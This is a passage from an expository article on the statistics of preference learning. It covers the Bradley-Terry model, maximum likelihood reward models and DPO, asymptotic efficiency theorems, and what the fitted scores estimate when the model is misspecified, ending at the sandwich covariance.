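# How far asymptotic optimality results for preference learning hold when the preference model is wrong

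## Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. To train a language model this way, a person usually reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. Many thousands of these judgments are used to train a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one of several stages of current training, along with imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

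Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to connect numerical scores to preference judgments. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians have since applied it to wine tasting, journal citations and animal behaviour.

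*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought preference comparisons into deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. In some domains, people found this easier than giving an absolute score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applied the method to written answers. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs.

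Labelers in that project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a judgment is better treated as random. The pair probability $p_{ij}$ is the true probability that a randomly drawn judgment will be for option $i$ over option $j$. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers judged independently, 73% agreement would correspond to a pair probability of roughly 0.84 for the favoured answer. We cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether labelers disagreed because they were careless or because they wanted different things.

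### The model and its additivity rule

The Bradley-Terry model gives every option $i$ a single score $s_i$ and assumes

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are $p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})$, and a little algebra turns the formula into a statement about their logarithm:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=s_i-s_j.$$

Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a pair probability of 0.73.

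Log-odds therefore add along a chain of options. The log-odds of $i$ over $j$ plus those of $j$ over $k$ are $(s_i-s_j)+(s_j-s_k)=s_i-s_k$, which are the log-odds of $i$ over $k$. Conversely, if log-odds add in this way for every three options, we can construct scores that fit the model. We choose any option as a reference, give it score zero, and set every other option's score to its log-odds against the reference. Additivity then guarantees that the score differences match the log-odds for all the remaining pairs. The model is therefore wrong exactly when additivity fails for some three options.

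If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 2/3 (odds of 2) and B to answer C with probability 3/4 (odds of 3), the Bradley-Terry model implies that the odds of A against C are 2 × 3 = 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. With C's score set to zero, B's score is log 3 ≈ 1.10 and A's is log 6 ≈ 1.79. The model needs fewer comparisons because it can predict the preference between A and C without comparing them directly. But that prediction can be wrong, since people may not actually prefer A to C six times in seven.

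One common justification for the Bradley-Terry model starts with a judge who perceives each option's score with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The model follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. The exact shape of the error distribution is therefore a fairly mild assumption compared with the much stronger one that a single number per option suffices.

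### Maximum likelihood and the score equations

In practice the scores are unknown and the judgments are the data. Let $m_{ij}$ be the number of times annotators compared $i$ with $j$, and $c_{ij}$ the number of times they preferred $i$. The counts $m_{ij}$ reflect the sampling plan, that is, how often each pair goes to annotators. If judgments are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the observed data is, up to a constant,

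$$\ell(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big[c_{ij}\log\sigma(s_i-s_j)+c_{ji}\log\sigma(s_j-s_i)\Big].$$

This is the log-likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimates are the scores that maximize it, and so make the collected judgments most probable.

To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to one option's score $s_k$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so each win of $k$ over $j$ contributes $1-p_{kj}$ and each loss contributes $-p_{kj}$, with $p_{kj}$ now standing for the fitted probability. Adding these up and setting the total to zero gives

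$$\sum_j c_{kj}=\sum_j m_{kj}\,\sigma(s_k-s_j)\quad\text{for every option }k.$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that $k$ won. The right side is its expected number of wins, given the fitted scores and the opponents it met. Statisticians call these the score equations, where "score" means the derivative of the log-likelihood, not the score of an option. The log-likelihood is concave, so any solution is a maximum.

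The equations depend on each option's total number of wins but not on which options it beat. The table shows two datasets comparing A, B and C, each with 84 judgments per pair.

| Pair | Wins of the first option, data set 1 | Wins of the first option, data set 2 | Fitted wins, either data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 56 | 68 | 56 |
| B against C | 63 | 75 | 63 |
| A against C | 72 | 60 | 72 |

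In both data sets, A has 128 wins in total, B has 91 and C has 33, so maximum likelihood gives the same scores for both. These scores fit the first set perfectly. In the second, the comparisons of A with B and B with C together imply odds of about 35 to 1 for A over C, while the direct comparison gives 2.5 to 1. An analyst can detect this conflict only by comparing the fitted and observed wins for each pair, not from the scores alone.

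### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A language model can produce endlessly many answers, so a separate free score for each would be useless for answers that nobody has judged. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function $r(x,y)$ of the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. Developers typically take a language model, remove its output layer, and attach a small new layer that outputs one number. They then minimise, averaged over all comparisons,

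$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one passed over. This is the negative of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so minimising it is maximum likelihood.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fitting only the network's last, linear layer, with its internal features held fixed, is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The score equations then require the feature totals of the chosen answers to equal their expected values under the fitted model, but no longer require each answer's number of wins to equal its expected value. If length is one of the features, for instance, the total length of the answers people chose must equal the total length expected under the fitted model.

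Once there is a reward model, the usual next step is to look for a policy, meaning the language model considered as a rule $\pi(y\mid x)$ for choosing answers, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

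Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that solves the problem above has a known form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The loss for one comparison is then

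$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss, which is the same likelihood as before with the reward written in terms of the policy. DPO thus removes a stage of training but keeps the assumption about preferences. Rafailov and colleagues claim statistical guarantees for it only "under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution".

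### When the data determine the scores

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores, and hence the probabilities, unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and analysts fix it by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. This convention is enough only if the comparisons connect all the options. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparisons as a graph, with options as points and a line between any two that annotators have compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. Reward data are an extreme case because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the likelihood leaves $r(x,y)$ free up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. This does not affect the policy above, since a bonus that depends only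 on the prompt favours no answer over another. However, a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another need not reflect any judgment that the first answer is better.

A finite estimate can also fail to exist. If C loses every comparison, lowering its score always raises the likelihood, so the best score for C is minus infinity. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite estimates exist if and only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that when this condition fails, some fitted probabilities are exactly 0 or 1 and the usual algorithms converge slowly or not at all.

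Preference data for language models routinely violate Ford's condition. When a single labeler ranks several answers to a prompt, no answer beats one ranked above it, so the top answer beats all the others. If each answer had its own free score, maximum likelihood would push the scores to infinity on every such prompt. Reward models stay finite in practice because all answers share one network and because developers use early stopping and penalties on large values. The estimator that developers run therefore differs somewhat from the textbook one, even if the preference model is correct.

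### Precision and the right target

An estimator is a rule for computing an estimate from data, and its target is the population quantity it is meant to recover. It is consistent if the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the target, with probability approaching one, as the number of judgments $N$ grows. For most well-behaved estimators, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a pair probability of 2/3, the observed share of wins in 84 judgments has a typical error of about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many judgments. When the error is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, its distribution approaches a bell curve of fixed width, whose variance is called the large-sample variance. Efficiency theorems compare estimators by this variance.

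A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data. This can easily happen with the Bradley-Terry model because it has few parameters. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ pair probabilities for $n$ options, but only $n-1$ free parameters in the model. For a hundred options, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 parameters.

Suppose the true pair probabilities equal the proportions in data set 2, and annotators judge each pair equally often. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimate of the probability of A over C converges to 6/7, but the true value is 5/7. If the target is this pair probability, the estimate converges to the wrong number, and its standard error does not reflect the discrepancy.

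Practitioners have long known that the model is an approximation. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people go on making mistakes however large the difference in quality, and that keeps every fitted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. An error rate of this kind is easy to patch. Three other departures go deeper:

- **Cycles:** people may on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.
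- **Disagreement between people:** each person may follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of their own, and yet the pooled judgments will in general not follow it with any single set of scores.
- **Dependence on context:** the preference between two options may change with something outside them, as when tasters favour whichever sample comes first.

The case for maximum likelihood as the best large-sample procedure rests on theorems about variance that assume some set of scores reproduces every pair probability. This raises the question of what those theorems guarantee when no set of scores does.

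## What asymptotic optimality proves when the model is correct

Suppose for now that some set of scores reproduces every pair probability. Maximum likelihood then has the right target. The theory of how precisely it estimates those scores starts from the curvature of the log-likelihood.

### Fisher information as a network of comparisons

A sharply peaked log-likelihood lets us estimate the scores precisely, because even a small change in them makes the observed judgments much less probable. Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true scores. For one judgment between $i$ and $j$, the log-likelihood depends only on $s_i-s_j$, and its second derivative in that difference is $-p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, whichever option wins. The information is therefore $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the two options are equally good. If annotators prefer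 one option 95% of the time, the information is less than a fifth of that maximum.

Adding up all the comparisons gives a matrix $I$. For any small change $h$ in the scores,

$$h^\top I\,h=\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(h_i-h_j)^2,\qquad w_{ij}=m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}).$$

This matrix is a weighted graph Laplacian. Its graph is the comparison graph from the previous section, and the line between $i$ and $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the sum at zero, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. It does have an inverse on score differences, which is enough to give their variances.

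Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each line is a resistor with conductance $w_{ij}$. The large-sample variance of an estimated score difference is then the effective resistance between the two options, which is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole network between them. As in any circuit, resistances add in series and conductances add in parallel, and an extra comparison anywhere in the network can lower the resistance between two options but never raise it.

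### Three equally good options

Suppose three options are equally good and each pair has $n$ judgments. The saturated model gives every pair its own free probability, so it estimates the log-odds of A over B from only the $n$ direct judgments. These carry information $n/4$, so the variance of the estimate is about $4/n$.

The Bradley-Terry model adds a second route from A to B, through C. The direct resistor has resistance $4/n$, and the two resistors through C have a total resistance of $8/n$. The two routes are in parallel, so their conductances add to $n/4+n/8=3n/8$, and the variance is about $8/(3n)$. With 84 judgments per pair, the standard error falls from about 0.22 to 0.18. To get the same precision from direct comparisons alone, annotators would have to judge A against B 126 times.

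In large samples, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the log-odds of A over B is a weighted average. The direct log-odds get a weight of two thirds, and the indirect log-odds, which are the log-odds of A over C plus those of C over B, get one third. If the model is correct, the direct and indirect figures differ only by noise, so averaging them introduces no bias. If log-odds do not add, part of the difference is real, and averaging biases the estimate no matter how many judgments are collected.

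The gain grows quickly with the number of options. For any pair, the ratio of the Bradley-Terry variance to the direct variance is the pair's weight times its effective resistance, and over all pairs these ratios sum to the number of options minus one. If annotators compare every pair of $M$ options, the average ratio is therefore $2/M$, whatever the scores. For a hundred options it is 2%, which is 99 free parameters divided by 4,950 pair probabilities, so the whole reduction in variance comes from the model's restriction.

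The variance of a single score, unlike the variance of a difference between two scores, depends on the convention that fixes the scores' overall level. In the three-option example, A's score has variance $8/(9n)$ if the scores sum to zero and $8/(3n)$ if C's score is set to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, 2022) compares such conventions and recommends the sum-to-zero convention for applied work.

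### Local asymptotic normality

Maximum likelihood achieves a variance equal to the inverse information. To show that no other estimator does better, the theory reduces the problem about $N$ judgments to one about a single Gaussian observation.

Suppose annotators judge one pair 400 times, and the pair probability is either 0.50 or 0.55. The expected number of wins is 200 or 220, with a standard deviation of about 10, so an analyst who chooses 0.55 when there are more than 210 wins is wrong about 16% of the time, whichever probability is true. With 40,000 judgments and a choice between 0.500 and 0.505, the error rate is again about 16%. With a hundred times the data, a difference one tenth as large is therefore equally hard to detect. Since differences much larger than this are easy to detect and much smaller ones nearly impossible, the useful alternatives to compare with a parameter $\theta$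 have the form $\theta+h/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of judgments and $h$ is fixed.

Write $P^N_\theta$ for the distribution of $N$ independent judgments, on pairs drawn at random from the sampling plan, and $I_\theta$ for the information in one of them. The model is locally asymptotically normal at $\theta$ if

$$\log\frac{dP^N_{\theta+h/\sqrt N}}{dP^N_\theta}=h^\top\Delta_N-\tfrac12\,h^\top I_\theta h+o_P(1),\qquad \Delta_N\to\mathcal N(0,I_\theta)\ \text{ under }P^N_\theta,$$

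where $o_P(1)$ stands for a remainder that vanishes in probability. This is the definition that Duchi (2021), in *A few notes on contiguity, asymptotics, and local asymptotic normality*, uses, with the Fisher information in the role of the matrix. If the data were instead a single draw $X$ from a Gaussian with unknown mean $h$ and known covariance $I_\theta^{-1}$, the log-likelihood ratio would have exactly this form, with $I_\theta X$ in place of $\Delta_N$ and no remainder. For large $N$, then, estimating the parameter near $\theta$ is as hard as estimating the mean of one Gaussian observation.

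A Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood shows that the Bradley-Terry model meets the definition. The first-order term sums the differences between actual and expected wins, so it approaches a Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The second-order term depends only on how often each pair was compared, not on who won. The third-order terms shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. Duchi proves the property for a much wider class of models, requiring only that the square root of the density be differentiable in an average sense.

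### The convolution theorem

Let $q(\theta)$ be the target, a smooth function of the parameter such as one score difference or one pair probability, and let $\dot q$ be its gradient. An estimator $T_N$ is regular if its error $\sqrt N\,\big(T_N-q(\theta+h/\sqrt N)\big)$, when the truth is $\theta+h/\sqrt N$, has a limiting distribution $Q$ that is the same for every $h$. The idea is that an undetectable change in the truth should not alter how the estimator errs. Jaroslav Hájek and, independently, Nobuo Inagaki showed in 1970 that every regular estimator in a locally asymptotically normal model satisfies

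$$Q=\nu*\mathcal N\big(0,\ \dot q^\top I_\theta^{-1}\dot q\big)$$

for some distribution $\nu$. The star denotes convolution, the distribution of a sum of two independent quantities. The large-sample error of any regular estimator is thus an unavoidable Gaussian error plus independent noise, and the noise can only spread it out. Maximum likelihood has no added noise. Nor is it alone in this, since the posterior mean under a smooth prior typically reaches the same limit.

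In the three-option example, the direct estimate has variance $4/n$, of which $8/(3n)$ is unavoidable and $4/(3n)$ comes from the noise. That noise is one third of the discrepancy between the direct and indirect comparisons of A and B. Efficient estimation discards this discrepancy because it is independent of the scores when the model is correct. An analyst checking whether preferences run in cycles would look at this discrepancy.

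*The Convolution Theorem of Hájek and Le Cam* (Janssen and Ostrovski, 2013) gives a short proof for a single parameter. It splits the estimator's scaled error into the efficient part, $\Delta_N/I_\theta$, and a remainder. In the limit, the efficient part contains all the information in the data about $h$. Regularity means that the estimator's distribution shifts with $h$, as does that of the efficient part, so the remainder's distribution does not depend on $h$. Basu's theorem then implies that the two parts are independent.

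The older Cramér-Rao inequality has the same right-hand side. The lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Estimation* state that it holds at every sample size and that it bounds the variance of any unbiased estimator from below by $\dot q^\top I_\theta^{-1}\dot q/N$. But the maximum likelihood scores in a Bradley-Terry model have a small probability of being infinite, so they have no finite mean and cannot be unbiased. The convolution theorem does not have this problem because it concerns limiting distributions.

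It applies only to regular estimators, though. This excludes rules such as Hodges' estimator, which beats the bound at a single parameter value.

### The local asymptotic minimax theorem

The second theorem drops the restriction to regular estimators and compares worst cases instead. For any estimators $T_N$ at all,

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\ \liminf_{N\to\infty}\ \sup_{\|h\|\le c}\ \mathbb E_{\theta+h/\sqrt N}\Big[N\big(T_N-q(\theta+h/\sqrt N)\big)^2\Big]\ \ge\ \dot q^\top I_\theta^{-1}\dot q .$$

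Over a neighbourhood of the truth whose radius is a large fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt N$, no estimator can asymptotically get its largest expected squared error below the inverse-information variance. Corresponding bounds hold for many other symmetric measures of error.

The reason is easiest to see in the Gaussian problem. The slides *Local Asymptotics and Optimality* state that, for a Gaussian observation with an unknown mean, no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the observation itself. Let the mean be $h$ and the variance $v$. Always guessing zero gives no error when $h=0$ but a large error when $h$ is large. To cover all other estimators, suppose $h$ is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The smallest possible average error is then $v\tau^2/(v+\tau^2)$, which approaches $v$ as $\tau^2$ grows. Since an estimator's worst-case error is at least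 as large as its average error, it must be at least $v$.

An estimator that attains the bound is locally asymptotically minimax. Maximum likelihood attains it when the model is correct and regular. For Bradley-Terry scores, however, the maximum likelihood estimate has a positive probability of being infinite at every finite $N$, so its expected squared error is infinite. The result still holds if the analyst caps the loss or keeps the scores within a bounded range.

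### When the number of options grows

Both theorems fix the number of parameters and let the number of judgments grow. Comparison data often grow instead by adding new options, with few judgments on each. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2022) proves a version for this case, in which the number of options $M$ goes to infinity, each pair enters the data independently with probability $a$, and each pair that enters receives $L$ judgments.

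Their Theorem 4.7 assumes that the gap between the highest and lowest scores stays below a fixed bound. It considers all score vectors within $\varepsilon_M$ of the truth in every coordinate, where $\varepsilon_M$ is any radius of larger order than $1/\sqrt{MaL}$. Over that set, the worst-case expected squared error of any estimator, summed over the options, is at least

$$\big(1+o(1)\big)\,\frac{1}{aL}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\Big)^{-1}.$$

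The inner sum, multiplied by $aL$, is the expected information about option $i$'s score when the other scores are known. If all options are equally good, the total bound is about $4/(aL)$, or $4/(aLM)$ per option. The neighbourhood's radius must be at least of order $1/\sqrt{MaL}$, because in a smaller neighbourhood a fixed guess at the centre would be more accurate than any estimate that uses the data.

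Gao and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood attains this constant. With probability approaching one, its actual squared error equals the expression above up to a factor that tends to one. They assume that $Ma$, roughly the number of opponents per option, grows faster than $\log M$, which is barely more than is needed for the comparison graph to be connected. The proof approximates the error in option $i$'s score by the option's wins minus its expected wins, divided by the information about $i$.

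The comparison is with the spectral estimator, also known as rank centrality, which uses a random walk among the options. The walk moves more readily from the current option to opponents that won a larger share of their comparisons with it. If the model is correct, the long-run share of time spent at option $i$ is proportional to $e^{s_i}$, so its logarithm estimates the score. The two estimators converge at the same rate, but the spectral one has a larger constant unless all scores are equal. For example, if half the options have score 0 and half have score 2, the formulas give about $5.6/(aL)$ for maximum likelihood and $7.4/(aL)$ for the spectral estimator, or 31% more. In simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 options and one judgment per compared pair, the errors closely matched the predictions.

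A 31% difference in squared error matters because it saves about a quarter of the annotation budget. These theorems are about such differences in the constant factor in the error, between estimators that all converge to the same correct value.

### Whole rankings or pairs

The InstructGPT researchers split each ranking into pairs. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study how much accuracy this loses when estimating the reward. They assume the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of $K$ answers. The labeler picks the top answer with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then picks each next answer in the same way from those that remain. The reward is a linear function $\theta^\top\phi$ of known features $\phi$ of the prompt and answer.

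Under these assumptions both methods converge to the true $\theta$. Maximising the likelihood of the full rankings gives a large-sample variance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives $V=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb E[GG^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the expected curvature of the pairwise log-likelihood for one ranking and $G$ is its gradient. If the pairs were independent, the middle factor would equal $\Sigma$ and $V$ would reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}$. Pairs from one ranking are not independent, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The full likelihood accounts for this dependence and so gives the smaller variance.

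The size of the loss is easy to work out for equally good answers that each have a free score. The variance of a score difference, per ranking, is

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K-H_K}\ \text{ for full rankings},\qquad \frac{8(K+1)}{3K}\ \text{ for split pairs},\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K .$$

| Answers per ranking | Full ranking | Split into pairs | Split pairs, if wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
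| 3 | 3.43 | 3.56 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.59 | 2.96 | 0.89 |

For the four to nine answers that InstructGPT's labelers ranked, splitting raises the variance by only 6% to 14%. But as the last column shows, an analyst who counts the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent judgments reports less than a third of the true variance. The point estimate is still consistent, but the standard error is much too small.

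The full likelihood's advantage also depends on stronger assumptions, since Plackett-Luce describes how people choose among many answers, not just between two. Zhu and colleagues add that a good reward estimate can still produce a bad policy, so they use pessimistic estimation.

### The premises, and neural reward models

Taken together, the results rest on six premises:

- The logistic curve correctly links score differences to pair probabilities.
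- Each option has one score, whoever judges it and whatever it competes with.
- Judgments are independent, or the likelihood includes their dependence.
- The data identify the parameter, and its dimension stays small relative to the number of judgments.
- The Fisher information is non-singular, apart from directions that do not affect the target.
- The target is a smooth function of the parameter.

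*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) proves asymptotic normality for a general class of comparison models, not only those with a logistic curve. Each model has its own curve and hence its own variance formula. The theory requires the analyst to know the right curve in advance. Whether the first three premises hold depends largely on how people judge. For large neural reward models, the other three premises are doubtful even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

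Even in a correct model, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong value if the number of scores to estimate grows with the number of judgments. Suppose annotators never compare A with B, but compare each of them once with each of $M$ other options. An option that beats both, or loses to both, carries no information about how A compares with B. For each of the rest, the likelihood is highest when its score lies halfway between A's and B's. Among these options, the odds that A beat the option and B lost to it, rather than the reverse, are the true odds of A over B. But because the option's fitted score is halfway between theirs, the model fits those odds with only half the difference between A's and B's scores. The estimated log-odds of A over B therefore converge to twice the true value as $M$ grows. If people prefer A to B with probability 3/4, the estimate tends to 9/10. The number of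 judgments grows without limit, but each new option adds only two judgments and another score to estimate. Han and colleagues' guarantee for this design requires the number of judgments per compared pair to grow faster than $(\log M)^2$.

Reward data are sparser still. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with a public chatbot arena, where 130 language models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward data set, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many judgments as answers, and estimating rewards depends on the features or network that the answers share.

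If a developer fits only a linear last layer on fixed features, the classical theory can still apply. The information in one judgment is the average of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the pair probability and $x$ is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors. This average reduces to the graph Laplacian when the features only label the options. A few thousand features and many more judgments may be enough for the theory to apply. But Zhu and colleagues note that they hold the features fixed only to simplify the analysis, and that InstructGPT's features could be trained along with the last layer. A network with billions of trainable weights and perhaps a hundred thousand judgments is far from the setting of the theorems.

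Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model converges when the network maps fixed embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each prompt and answer) to a reward. Because they assume only that the true reward is smooth, the rate is slower and depends on the dimension of the embedding. With 16 dimensions and one moderate choice of their smoothness constants, the guaranteed error in a reward difference shrinks roughly like $N^{-1/10}$. Halving it would then take about a thousand times as many judgments, compared with four times as many at a rate of $N^{-1/2}$. Language models' embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real rewards may be much simpler than the worst case the bound covers, but the proof shows only consistency, not efficiency.

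The information matrix of a neural network is also usually singular. A common kind of hidden unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every reward the same, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Like the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores, this flatness alone is harmless if the target is a reward difference rather than a weight. But where a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights have no effect, and the quadratic approximation behind local asymptotic normality can fail. And when weights outnumber judgments, moving the weights in some flat directions may well change the reward of answers nobody has compared.

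The theorems also apply to the parameters that maximize the likelihood, which training may not find. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds them, and their convergence result holds only if the fitted network's loss is close enough to the best attainable. Early stopping may improve a network's predictions, but the efficiency of maximum likelihood does not explain that improvement.

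Unlike a difference between two rewards, the reward of the best answer is not a smooth target, because the maximum of two scores has a kink where they are equal. In the three-option example with 84 judgments per pair, A and B have the same true score, and the higher of their estimated scores exceeds it by about 0.07 on average, even though each estimate is nearly unbiased. This excess and the standard error both shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so the excess never becomes negligible relative to the standard error. For a target with such a kink, there is no inverse-information variance for an estimator to attain, even when the model is correct.

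## What maximum likelihood estimates when the model is wrong

When no set of scores reproduces every pair probability, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores still settle down as judgments accumulate. The log-likelihood is a sum over judgments, so its average approaches its expected value. Write $\mu_{ij}$ for the share of judgments that the sampling plan gives to the pair $i,j$, and $q_{ij}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$ for the probability that the scores $s$ imply. The expected log-likelihood of one judgment is, up to a constant,

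$$L(s)=\sum_{i<j}\mu_{ij}\big[p_{ij}\log q_{ij}+(1-p_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\big].$$

The true probabilities $p_{ij}$ do not depend on $s$. Maximising $L$ is therefore the same as minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\mu_{ij}\Big[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}\Big],$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the fitted probabilities from the true ones, averaged over the sampling plan. The minimiser $s^*$ is the pseudo-true parameter, and maximum likelihood converges to it. If the model is correct, the minimum is zero and $s^*$ is the true vector of scores. Otherwise $s^*$ is only the closest the model can get.

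Peter Huber worked out the large-sample behaviour of maximum likelihood under a wrong model in 1967. White developed this work into a theory of inference for econometricians in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). According to White, the estimator has a well-defined limit, which may not be the parameter of interest, and the standard tests are invalid. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later monograph, Shalizi describes this approach as using a more accommodating definition of consistency, in which the estimate has to approach the best approximation to the truth rather than the truth itself.

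"Best" here means best only for one measure of distance and one sampling plan. An analyst who cared about the squared error of the pair probabilities, or about a single pair, would choose different scores.

### Three options whose log-odds do not add

Suppose people prefer option 1 to option 2 with probability 0.6, option 2 to option 3 with probability 0.6, and option 1 to option 3 with probability 0.9. These preferences give a consistent ranking, since option 1 beats both others and option 3 loses to both. But the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified for them. Under that model, the odds of preferring 1 to 3 must equal the product of the other two odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. The true odds are 9.

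Annotators see each pair equally often. Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives the score equations from the first section with true probabilities in place of observed shares. For option 1,

$$\sigma(s_1-s_2)+\sigma(s_1-s_3)=0.6+0.9=1.5.$$

Reversing the order of the options and swapping winners with losers leaves the example unchanged, so the two adjacent gaps must have the same size, $g$. Then $\sigma(g)+\sigma(2g)=1.5$. Substituting $x=e^{-g}$ gives $3x^3+x^2+x=1$, whose root is $x\approx0.469$, so $g\approx0.756$.

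The fitted probabilities are therefore 0.681, 0.681 and 0.819. Each is off by 0.081, because the fit must match option 1's total wins. It overestimates option 1's wins over option 2 and underestimates its wins over option 3 by the same amount. The fitted log-odds of option 1 over option 3 are 1.51, whereas the true log-odds are $\log 9\approx2.20$.

### The sandwich covariance

The error around the pseudo-true parameter still shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and still approaches a Gaussian, but its variance changes. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, derives the new formula in a few lines. At the estimate $\hat s$ the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero, and a Taylor expansion around $s^*$ gives

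$$0=\nabla\ell(\hat s)\approx\nabla\ell(s^*)+\nabla^2\ell(s^*)\,(\hat s-s^*).$$

Let $J$ be the expected curvature for one judgment at $s^*$, with its sign reversed so that it is positive, and let $K$ be the variance of the gradient for one judgment. By the law of large numbers $-\nabla^2\ell(s^*)/N$ approaches $J$. The gradient has mean zero at $s^*$, since that is where $L$ peaks, so by the central limit theorem $\nabla\ell(s^*)/\sqrt N$ approaches a Gaussian with variance $K$. Solving for the error,

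$$\sqrt N\,(\hat s-s^*)\approx J^{-1}\,\frac{\nabla\ell(s^*)}{\sqrt N}\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(0,\;J^{-1}KJ^{-1}\big).$$

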